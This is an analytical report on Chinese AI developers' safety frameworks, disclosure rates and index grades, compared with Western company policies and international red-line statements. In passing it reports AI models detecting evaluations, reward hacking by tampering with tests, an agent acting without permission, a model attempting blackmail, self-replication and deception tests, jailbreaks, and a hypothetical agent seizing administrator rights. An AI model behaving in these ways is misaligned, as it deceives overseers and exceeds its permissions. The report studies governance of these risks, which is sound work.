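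The two documents differ more in how they use comparisons. Meta includes a catastrophic outcome in its framework only if people could not cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, Meta's baseline doesn't rise each time a competitor releases a better model. A company that competes with free Chinese models may struggle to keep to it.

OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register to use their most capable cyber models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Zhipu's temporary restrictions. The comparison is fair, though permanent restrictions also have a drawback, as Hugging Face found during its break-in. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, addressed the problem in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published two weeks before the GLM-5.3 announcement. Tse and colleagues cite it in support of staged release,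 in which a developer opens access gradually so that it and defenders can watch how people use the model at each step. Staged release is therefore not a specifically Chinese idea, and neither is the worst-case testing that OpenAI tried a year earlier.

In substance, the open-weight framework compares well with these Western practices. It covers tiers of attackers, worst-case testing, data filtering and societal resilience in one document about open models. Its weakness is again that it binds no one, not even Zhipu, which supplied its main example. Meta, by contrast, makes its Chief AI Officer responsible for approving deployment. Tse and colleagues also accept that actors with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. GLM-5.3 came out before the framework did, so the first real test will be whether Zhipu names a zone for its next model of that kind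 and publishes the results of a worst-case test before uploading the weights.

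## What Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies have published

No Chinese developer appears to have published its own safety framework. Information about how Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek handle severe risks is spread across technical reports, a journal article, a survey and model cards (short documents that describe a model's performance and limits). Some of these contain useful test results, but they mostly describe models the company has already decided to release, whereas a framework commits the company in advance to how it will respond to a bad result.

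The best evidence that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks comes from two successive editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The late 2025 edition lists "No safety framework publicly found" for all three, next to summaries of five Western frameworks. The July 2026 edition reports the same for the three companies and for the French company Mistral. The evidence is weaker for developers outside the index, such as Moonshot and ByteDance. METR's December 2025 list of twelve company policies included no Chinese companies, and Zhu still counted twelve policies in September 2026.

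### Zhipu and its Seoul promise

Of the three, only Zhipu had promised to publish a framework, and it agreed in Seoul to do so by February 2025. It still hadn't published one when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral, a French company that signed the same commitments, is just as late.

Zhipu has published other things that might count towards its promise. In April 2026 the institute surveyed nine companies about whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and general safety practices. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to reply, and the institute published the replies. This partly fulfils the Seoul promise to explain publicly how a company is carrying out its commitments. The institute's reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, and credited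 it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally. However, Zhipu's reply describes what it does now, and it could stop doing those things without telling anyone.

Zhipu came closer to meeting its Seoul commitments with the delayed release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It held back the weights over a severe risk and published the model's scores on hacking tests, but not the threshold it had promised.

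Zhipu has therefore partly met some of its lesser duties but has not met the main one. It could still do so by adopting the open-weight framework, which it helped write, and adding its own cutoffs and the name of the person who decides.

### Alibaba

Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so it has not broken a promise by publishing nothing. The Future of Life Institute lists it as a signatory of the Chinese industry commitments, which is firmer evidence that it signed than the acknowledgement in CAICT's report. Under those commitments, companies should have a safety leader and a specialised team, and Alibaba seems to have something like this. According to the institute, the team that builds the Qwen models works on model-level safety, and Alibaba's security team forms a second layer.

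Alibaba did not answer the survey, but the reviewers thought it disclosed more than its peers about misalignment propensity, meaning how readily a model acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. They also mentioned an incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission, and judged that the company had handled it properly.

This kind of disclosure is more useful than another benchmark score because outsiders can run benchmarks on Qwen themselves, but they can't see what an agent did on Alibaba's own computers unless Alibaba tells them. At the moment, readers learn that Alibaba handled one case well, but not how it would handle another. A framework would make such reports more informative by stating what the company does after an incident of a given seriousness.

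### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's most substantial safety publication is part of its peer-reviewed paper on the reasoning model R1, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The company tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own set of harmful questions, in many languages and with jailbreaks. It rated the model's safety as moderate without external safeguards, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when DeepSeek's risk control system screened the conversation. It acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. It also acknowledged that anyone could weaken a public model's safeguards by training it further.

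That account is candid, but it has two weaknesses as a substitute for a framework. The evaluation appeared eight months after R1's weights became public in January 2025, too late to affect the release. The tests also mostly measure whether a model refuses a harmful request. They provide little evidence of how much the model could help a determined person who gets past the refusal, which is what a threshold for biological weapons would need to cover.

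DeepSeek's record has improved since. It commissioned Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, published in November 2026, which covers the severe risks that the *Nature* paper mostly leaves out. In October, Concordia AI also reported in its newsletter on how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score in training without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the test. DeepSeek has now published or paid for evidence on both misuse and misbehaviour, but it still hasn't said what evidence would stop a release.

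### Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent

Concordia AI's newsletter reported on October 29, 2026 that Moonshot now curbs cyber offence in its Kimi models. Two weeks earlier it had covered a new safety department at ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models. A curb on hacking is the kind of safeguard needed for a model in the yellow zone, and a safety department could decide which zone a model is in, but neither is a framework. A safety department matters most when it can delay a launch that the product team wants, and a curb when users know what would lead the company to tighten or lift it.

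*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can detect when they are being evaluated. Readers may therefore learn little about Moonshot's models from more published test results unless the tests also improve.

MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025 but, like fellow signatory Zhipu, was absent from METR's list that December. Its absence has attracted much less attention than Zhipu's, partly because the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade MiniMax.

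MiniMax is based in Shanghai and Tencent in Shenzhen, so either could have to explain a high-risk product to its city government under local AI regulations passed in 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute, Shanghai lists high-risk AI products and reviews their compliance, while Shenzhen requires an advance assessment and a risk warning. Going by this summary, neither city requires a company to publish its reasoning. The institute notes that these rules don't apply to Zhipu in Beijing or to Alibaba and DeepSeek in Zhejiang.

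### The Future of Life Institute's ratings

The July 2026 index grades nine companies in six areas. The institute averages the grades of seven experts, though not every expert grades every area. The table shows the overall result and the two areas most relevant to safety frameworks. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Own framework? |
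|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Zhipu and Alibaba scored above an F for frameworks even though they don't have any. The reviewers gave them some credit for signing industry commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as generic, and a little more for having dedicated safety teams. xAI has a framework but scored only slightly higher, because its document doesn't identify who makes decisions and has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. Overall, xAI ranked below both Zhipu and Alibaba, evidently because of its poor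 record elsewhere.

The F grades for risk assessment are more worrying than the missing frameworks. This area covers what a company has actually done to test its current flagship model, including tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. Reviewers found little or nothing to assess at Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. (The Western leaders have gaps as well. No company in the index ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm.)

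Compared with the previous edition, Zhipu fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute had seen promising signs that some of the weaker companies might close the gap with the top three, but none of these Chinese companies did. The changes are small, and the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer in the meantime, so the lower grades may not reflect worse behaviour.

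There are other reasons to be cautious about the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel of sceptics would probably give less weight to existential safety, where all three Chinese companies got an F. The grades also rest mainly on public information, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test. The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies by giving reviewers a summary of China's regulations for each area, and the panel included Yi Zeng, a Beijing professor who heads an AI safety institute there.

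The grades are also somewhat out of date. Their evidence ends before Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, Moonshot and ByteDance took their steps, and DeepSeek let Concordia AI publish unflattering results. DeepSeek would now have a reasonable case for more than an F in risk assessment, but none of these events would change the entry for its framework.

### How many releases came with a safety result

In a count published in October 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun). For each model, it looked for a published safety result that it could match to that specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises Reuters' coverage, gives the main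 figures. The second and third rows below are calculated from those figures by subtraction.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for the model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result matched to the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

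The top row matters most for safety because a result published at launch shows that the company at least tested the model before releasing it, and customers can take the result into account. A later result can still warn users, as DeepSeek's *Nature* paper did, but the company cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

The 3.6% figure probably makes disclosure look worse than it is for the models that matter most. Every release counts equally, whether a company's flagship or a small variant for mobile phones. A developer that publishes one model in eight sizes and tests only the largest has a rate of 12.5%, even if the other seven are far too weak to help anyone attack a power grid. Companies that release many variants, as Alibaba does with Qwen, lower the average. The period also starts in 2021, before detailed safety reports were normal anywhere. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4,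 which did much to establish the practice, dates from March 2023.

The F grades for risk assessment, which concern only flagship models, suggest that the flagships at Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't done much better than the companies' other models. The count of 31 results can't confirm this, because the published figures don't separate flagships from minor releases. In principle, 31 could be a respectable number, since it would be enough to cover three flagships from each of the nine companies.

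The count leaves out private tests, and there are certainly some. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes CAICT's July 2025 tests of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two were presumably rated higher. CAICT withheld most of the names, so a company choosing between Qwen and GLM for its customer service knows that some of these models did worse than others, but not which ones.

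Naming them would have raised the share of releases with a safety result from 3.6% to 5.4% at most. That maximum assumes that all 15 were among the 857 releases, none was already among the 31, and SemiAnalysis would have accepted CAICT's results. Undisclosed tests could explain the low share only if companies ran hundreds of them.

Nobody seems to have calculated a comparable figure for Western companies, so the 3.6% can't show how far behind Chinese companies are. The nearest comparison is the AI Agent Index, a study of thirty leading agents built mainly in the United States and China. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the developers of only four of them (13%) publish a safety document specific to the agent. But the study covers a small group of prominent products rather than every release, and it mixes the two countries.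 A fair comparison could check what each company published on launch day for its best model of each year since 2023. Western companies would very likely do better on such a count, but probably not perfectly, since Meta launched Llama 4 without a safety report, according to the Chinese technology outlet Leikeji.

### Regulators who ask for something else

The best-supported explanation for the lack of publications is that Chinese companies answer to regulators who want private reports, mostly about other risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, finds that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority, and that the authorities still concentrate on information security and content control.

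In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reports on a state-led effort to build a safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

China's rules on incidents also direct information to the state. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) cites China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which require a provider that discovers illegal content or misuse to stop generating the content, fix the problem and promptly inform the authorities. Western companies report to governments too. Anthropic, for instance, said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its ordinary standard, but it had published that standard, so outsiders knew what would lead to a notification.

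But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the first Western frameworks appeared in 2023, when no law required them. The institute's reviewers also don't think it excuses the companies. They called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced systems. European law offers a partial test of how much regulators matter. If Chinese companies mainly produce what regulators ask for, those that sell powerful models in the EU should now be documenting how they handle severe risks, though the public may not see those documents.

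### Distance from the frontier

A developer whose models trail the best ones could reasonably think it needs a framework less urgently. By the time it reaches a dangerous capability, other developers will have had that capability for months, and it can learn from their tests and mistakes.

Sources disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, who in June put the American lead at six to nine months. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the lead in quality has largely disappeared, and reports that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could widen because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and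 a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The article's upper estimate of the gap is also nine months.

Even a nine-month lag is too short to explain the gap. In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether its newest model needed stricter biological safeguards. A company nine months behind would have faced the same decision in about February 2026, and would have needed its own threshold before then. Being behind is also not very reassuring when the company's model weights are public.

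### Small teams and scarce chips

Several people in the Chinese industry argued to the Asia Society that American limits on chip exports can make models less safe, because a developer with less computing power has less to spare for testing. This is plausible, since thorough tests of an agent can take many long runs, but it is also a convenient argument for people whose main complaint is the export controls. A company with too little computing power to run many tests can still write down what it will do with the results, since a framework takes a few people some months of work.

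A shortage of specialists may be a better version of this explanation. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But the research groups are concentrated at universities. If the people who can design a test for deception work at Tsinghua and not at Moonshot, Moonshot may have nobody to write the chapter on it.

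This fits some companies better than others. Alibaba is a very large company with its own security team, and reviewers gave both Alibaba and Zhipu credit for having dedicated safety staff. Zhipu also had enough expertise to help write a framework for other companies.

### Competition

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a blog post by DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu that spread widely in China in September 2026. Liu works on the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. He expects AI to match him at this within a year, but keeps going because he thinks other companies would build the same systems if he slowed down. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he writes. Liu is one engineer writing about his career, and he doesn't explain why DeepSeek has no framework. Still, a company whose staff think this way would find it hard to promise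 publicly to stop building these systems.

Competition also weakens existing rules. CSET, an American research center, translated China's national standard for generative AI services as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In a note, the translators doubt how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given "cutthroat competition" and the speed at which Chinese companies replace their models.

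Zhipu also faces pressure from investors. CAISI reports that the company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so, at a value of about $7 billion, and that it has announced plans to raise more money in Shanghai. If Zhipu promised in writing to withhold a future model, it would have to explain that promise to shareholders as a risk.

Western companies face the same pressures and published frameworks anyway, though several have since weakened their promises to pause for commercial reasons. Publishing may put a Chinese developer at a greater disadvantage, because the first to do so would accept limits that none of its domestic rivals has, while an American developer that publishes a framework joins its main competitors. This would also explain why a shared template is easier to produce than a company policy.

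### Doubt about the risks and about the people who warn of them

Some Chinese commentators regard Western safety reports as advertising. Leikeji notes that Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Google's analysis of how attackers misuse Gemini all appeared close to product launches. It adds, correctly, that a company that publishes nothing may still have safe models. This is the main limit on what can be concluded from the SemiAnalysis count. The argument about timing is weaker, because a safety report ought to appear at launch, when people decide whether to use the model.

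People can easily mistake distrust of particular AI companies for doubt about AI's dangers. Liu writes that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply and openly, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. But he takes the power of future AI seriously, and he favours open release because he worries that a few companies will keep it for themselves. Someone with that view could dislike Western safety frameworks because they justify withholding models, yet agree with much of what they say about biological weapons.

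The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found little evidence that Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek engages with existential risk. The companies may be silent because they doubt the risk, because the subject is politically sensitive, or because they believe the government should be the one to address it publicly. Doubt is a poor explanation in Zhipu's case, at least for cyber offence, since the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights over that risk.

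## How the frameworks compare with international scientific statements

Since 2023, many Chinese scientists have joined Western researchers in signing statements on extreme AI risks. Their warnings are similar to those from Anthropic and OpenAI that some Chinese commentators distrust. The Shanghai framework reuses some of the statements' wording, and Shanghai AI Lab took its first list of red lines from one of them, which it cited. The procedures around the red lines are closer to those in Western company policies, and the scientists called for more proof and more outside checking than the framework provides for.

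### What the scientists ask of developers

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together AI scientists and governance experts, mostly from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

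The Oxford meeting produced the strictest shutdown rule, which requires operators to immediately shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. Developers would also have to prove to regulators that their systems won't cross these lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

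Scientists meeting in Beijing on March 10–11, 2024, agreed on five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The statement places the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Under their proposals, governments would register large training runs, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules.

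IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting of September 2024, also proposed early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be close to a red line. Before deploying a model above such a threshold, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the model is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims.

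The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai on July 22–25, 2025, was about deception. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Concordia AI pointed out that earlier statements had mostly warned of future dangers, whereas this one described AI systems that already undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

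A fifth statement followed in London in 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected people outside governments with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Their requests included stronger safeguards on frontier models.

The remaining documents are closer to reviews than to lists of demands. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, updated in July 2026, mainly sets priorities for safety research on how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, reviews evidence and doesn't recommend policies, though it describes practices such as staged release and full access for auditors. In July 2026 a scientific panel set up by the United Nations published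 a preliminary report. Tse and colleagues cite it for the argument that developers urgently need shared, standardised risk thresholds.

### The Beijing red lines and the Shanghai ones

The table compares the five Beijing red lines, one of them split in two, with the nearest lines in the Shanghai framework. The descriptions come from Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 test report, the biological red line in version 1.0, and the list of areas in version 2.0. "Weaker" means that a developer could continue under the Shanghai rules with a system that the Beijing text would prohibit.

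| Beijing red line | Nearest Shanghai line | Shanghai compared with Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| No system can copy itself without human approval and help | An agent installs a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Weaker: the ability is only a warning sign |
| No system can improve itself, or create one as capable, without human approval and help | Uncontrolled AI research, defined as secretly pursuing a different goal | Absent from that definition |
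| No system acts to increase its power unduly | Loss of control in general | Absent as a separate line |
| No system substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Lowering barriers to harmful biological agents; chemical safety | Stronger for biology; same subject for chemistry; absent for nuclear weapons |
| No system can carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses | Cyber offence, with or without a human attacker | Weaker for attacks by the system itself, though the subject is broader |
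| No system can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other red lines | Dishonesty and deliberate underperformance in tests | Weaker: the warning comes earlier, but there is no ban on the ability |
| None | Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation | Stronger |

Three of the results are "weaker" for the same reason. The Beijing lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, but in the Shanghai framework an ability normally belongs on the yellow line, and the red line is the harm that may follow.

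This changes how to read the 2025 self-replication results, in which Shanghai AI Lab put some reasoning models in the yellow zone but none in the red. Under the Beijing wording, a model that can copy itself without help may already be over the line. It would be a weak defense to say that the testers approved the copying by setting up the experiment, because the Beijing text requires both approval and assistance, and it concerns what a system could do.

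The Shanghai version is more practical, since a ban on the mere ability to self-copy might soon rule out most useful software agents. But it requires someone to judge how likely escape is, which the Beijing signatories avoided by banning the ability.

The Shanghai wording is stricter than a Beijing red line only on biology. The Beijing signatories opposed AI that "substantially" increases people's ability to make weapons, and version 1.0 of the Shanghai framework has no such qualifier. I doubt the difference means much in practice, because neither text gives a test score or success rate.

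The gap on power-seeking is harder to explain. Suppose an agent that manages a company's computers keeps granting itself administrator rights it doesn't need. It hasn't copied itself or attacked anyone, and it may not have lied. The Beijing line covers this case directly. A developer using the Shanghai framework would have to classify it under the general heading of loss of control, and none of the Lab's seven test areas in 2025 was designed to detect it.

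### Warnings, proof, audits and stopping

The procedures differ more than the list of dangers does.

| What the scientists ask for | Shanghai framework | Compared with the statements |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning thresholds, with light testing below them and rigorous assurance above (Venice) | Yellow lines, with stronger safeguards for models that cross them | Same |
| A quantitative safety case before deployment (Venice) | Tests, followed by a judgment that the residual risk is acceptable | Weaker |
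| Independent audits before deployment (Venice) | Internal committees and review boards; the open-weight framework adds outside audits for models beyond the closed frontier | Weaker |
| Immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies (Oxford) | Suspension of development, deployment or both until safeguards have reduced the risk | Weaker |

Safety cases and sets of tests differ most visibly when results are unclear, as the Lab's were for biology and chemistry in 2025. The Shanghai rules allow a developer to treat a model with such results as yellow and deploy it with stronger safeguards. The Venice proposal would require the developer to convince the scientific community first that the model was safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve the argument before any further training or deployment.

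IDAIS has a good reason to ask for more than tests, which provide only a coarse understanding of a model. But the same statement says that the science needed to control very advanced AI doesn't exist yet. If nobody can write a convincing safety case, the Venice rule effectively bans deploying models above the threshold. Some signatories might welcome that. A developer that wants a procedure it can follow this year would choose the Shanghai framework and accept that its tests may have missed something.

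A template could more easily close the gap in outside checking. The Venice signatories wanted auditors to have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. The full access that Tse and colleagues recommend for open-weight models comes close, but they leave it to developers to let the auditors in. The Venice signatories also asked governments to make audits mandatory. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI cannot do this, but they could still recommend that no developer approve its own yellow-zone model.

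Taken literally, the 2023 Oxford rule on stopping implies that developers shouldn't publish the weights of any model that might plausibly cross a red line after modification, because they can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

However, Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

Views also differ on who the attackers will be. The London signatories worried about people with hardly any technical skill, whereas Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Both could be right if a skilled group does the difficult work and sells access to everyone else.

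### What the citations show

The clearest evidence of IDAIS's influence is in the Lab's 45-degree paper of December 2024. Yang and colleagues credit IDAIS with the idea of red lines, list all five from the Beijing statement, and place them on their graph. For the yellow line, they cite the Venice statement and follow it closely. Both texts call for little testing below the early-warning thresholds and "more rigorous assurance mechanisms" above them.

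Zhou Bowen, the Lab's director, suggested yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference in July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement and two months before the Venice statement. The red lines could therefore have come from the Beijing statement, but the yellow line can't have originated in the Venice statement, which can only have supplied some of the later wording.

The influence also weakened between the paper and the framework. By July 2025 the list had grown from five red lines to seven risk areas, power-seeking was no longer a separate item, and a red line now meant an outcome. In the abstract, the Lab describes red lines as "intolerable thresholds". This wording sounds closer to the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which also refer to intolerable risks, than to the Beijing statement.

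Concordia AI also took part in that discussion. At the Seoul summit, its chief executive, Brian Tse, called for international agreement on red lines, which he described as risks that may be intolerable to the international community (Concordia AI published his remarks). This definition is already close to the one in the Shanghai framework. The scientists may have had some indirect influence here, since *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits unofficial dialogues like the one in Beijing with informing official negotiations. Their influence on any particular phrase would be hard to prove.

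The phrase "global public good" is a weaker clue. It appears in the title of the Venice statement, in the 45-degree paper and in the Lab's first test report, always applied to AI safety. But Chinese officials use similar language. Premier Li Qiang called AI itself an international public good in 2025, so a Chinese laboratory could have picked up the expression without reading the Venice statement.

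The Shanghai statement of 2025 came too late to influence version 1.0. The Lab submitted its first test report on July 22, the day the dialogue opened, and presented the framework a few days later. The Lab had a full year to consider the statement before version 2.0, but that version's list of areas with red lines no longer names deception separately and shows no sign that the statement changed the framework's priorities.

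### People who worked on both

Many of the same people were involved in the frameworks and the international statements. The 45-degree paper's first two authors, Chao Yang and Chaochao Lu, signed the Venice statement, and Lu also worked on the Lab's first test report. Zhou attended the Shanghai dialogue, which the Lab helped to host. Tse and researchers from the Lab signed the dialogue's statement.

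This makes it difficult to say who influenced whom, and the Venice statement, signed by dozens of people, doesn't record who proposed which clause. Yang and Lu may have brought the early-warning idea home from Venice, or may just as easily have taken it there, since their director had presented a version of it that summer.

Zhipu has links as well. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. Neither signature bound the company. If Anthropic was right that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, the model is at least close to a red line that Zhang endorsed in 2024. (So is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has the same ability.)

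CAICT, the think tank that led the drafting of China's industry commitments, provides a better test of whether signing a statement affects what a signatory's institution publishes. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists CAICT's Wei Kai among the signatories in Shanghai. The statement called for verifiable red lines. The day after the dialogue ended, CAICT and its partners presented the revised industry commitments, which have none. The text was presumably finished by then, and Wei could not have rewritten it alone. Still, the case shows that an institution can publish weak commitments in the same week that one of its staff signs a strong statement.

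A company head's meeting with the scientists is weaker evidence of their influence than a signature on their statement. After agreeing on the Beijing red lines, the scientists presented them to Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Eleven months later, 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments. The meeting may have contributed to that decision, but the approaching Paris summit explains it at least as well.

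In the acknowledgements of the open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues thank Stephen Casper, a researcher on open-weight safety, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, both of whom had belonged to the writing group of the first *International AI Safety Report*. They also thank participants in a workshop that Concordia AI held with FAR.AI, whose chief executive, Adam Gleave, signed the first three IDAIS statements. These acknowledgements show that the paper had expert readers, but not which advice was taken or whether the readers agreed with the result.

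### A common source in company policies

Scientists and framework authors could also have arrived at similar wording because both had read documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before the first IDAIS meeting. The Venice signatories wrote that their early-warning approach builds on such policies, and Yang and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy in the same passage as the Venice statement. Both texts therefore name a common source for the yellow line.

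When the Lab's first test report introduces the debate about frontier risks, it cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR, as well as a 2024 paper by Google DeepMind researchers who tested models for persuasion, deception, cyber abilities and self-proliferation. The Lab has areas for all four, but the Beijing list omits persuasion. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the Lab's findings as a sign of convergence with American and British evaluations in both risks and methods.

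One can try to separate the explanations by looking at what the scientists asked for that most companies had not promised, such as a quantitative safety case and spending a third of the research budget on safety. If the scientific statements had been the main model for the Chinese documents, some of these demands should appear in them. Tse and colleagues include neither demand in the open-weight framework or in their account of version 2.0. The Chinese documents do include elements such as warning thresholds, tests at several stages and conditions for halting, but these are also on METR's list of elements common to company policies.

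This test has limits, because a guide for developers has no reason to include market access or the registration of training runs, which are matters for governments. The safety case may also have been considered a good idea but left out as impractical. Still, on the available evidence, the scientists supplied the term "red line" and the first list, and company practice is the likelier model for most of the procedure.

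Another possible source for the risk categories is the *International AI Safety Report*. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Splitting malfunctions into accidents and loss of control gives the four Shanghai categories. The report's first full edition came out six months before version 1.0, so borrowing is possible, though these are also fairly natural ways to divide the subject.

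### Three reports as grounds for urgency

In the open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues openly appeal to scientific authority. In their summary, they name the UN panel's preliminary report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Singapore Consensus, and describe all three as stressing the urgency of dealing with dual-use abilities and unmonitored misuse. They also use the reports for particular points, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about fifteen times on subjects from privacy to the way small risks add up over successive releases. They cite the Singapore Consensus four times and the UN report three times.

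Zhipu's name is on the framework, so it is partly a company document, and at least one developer has publicly endorsed this reading of the science. There is no Chinese company policy to compare it with. The twelve company policies that METR reviewed in December 2025 predate these three texts, which are all from 2026, but they could have cited earlier editions. Appeals to scientific consensus are evidently not a standard part of such policies, since they are not among the nine common elements METR identified.

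A developer can cite a report to show urgency without following its recommendations. Tse and colleagues open their chapter on thresholds with the UN panel's call for shared thresholds, but then leave each developer to make a "holistic judgment", which two companies could make quite differently.
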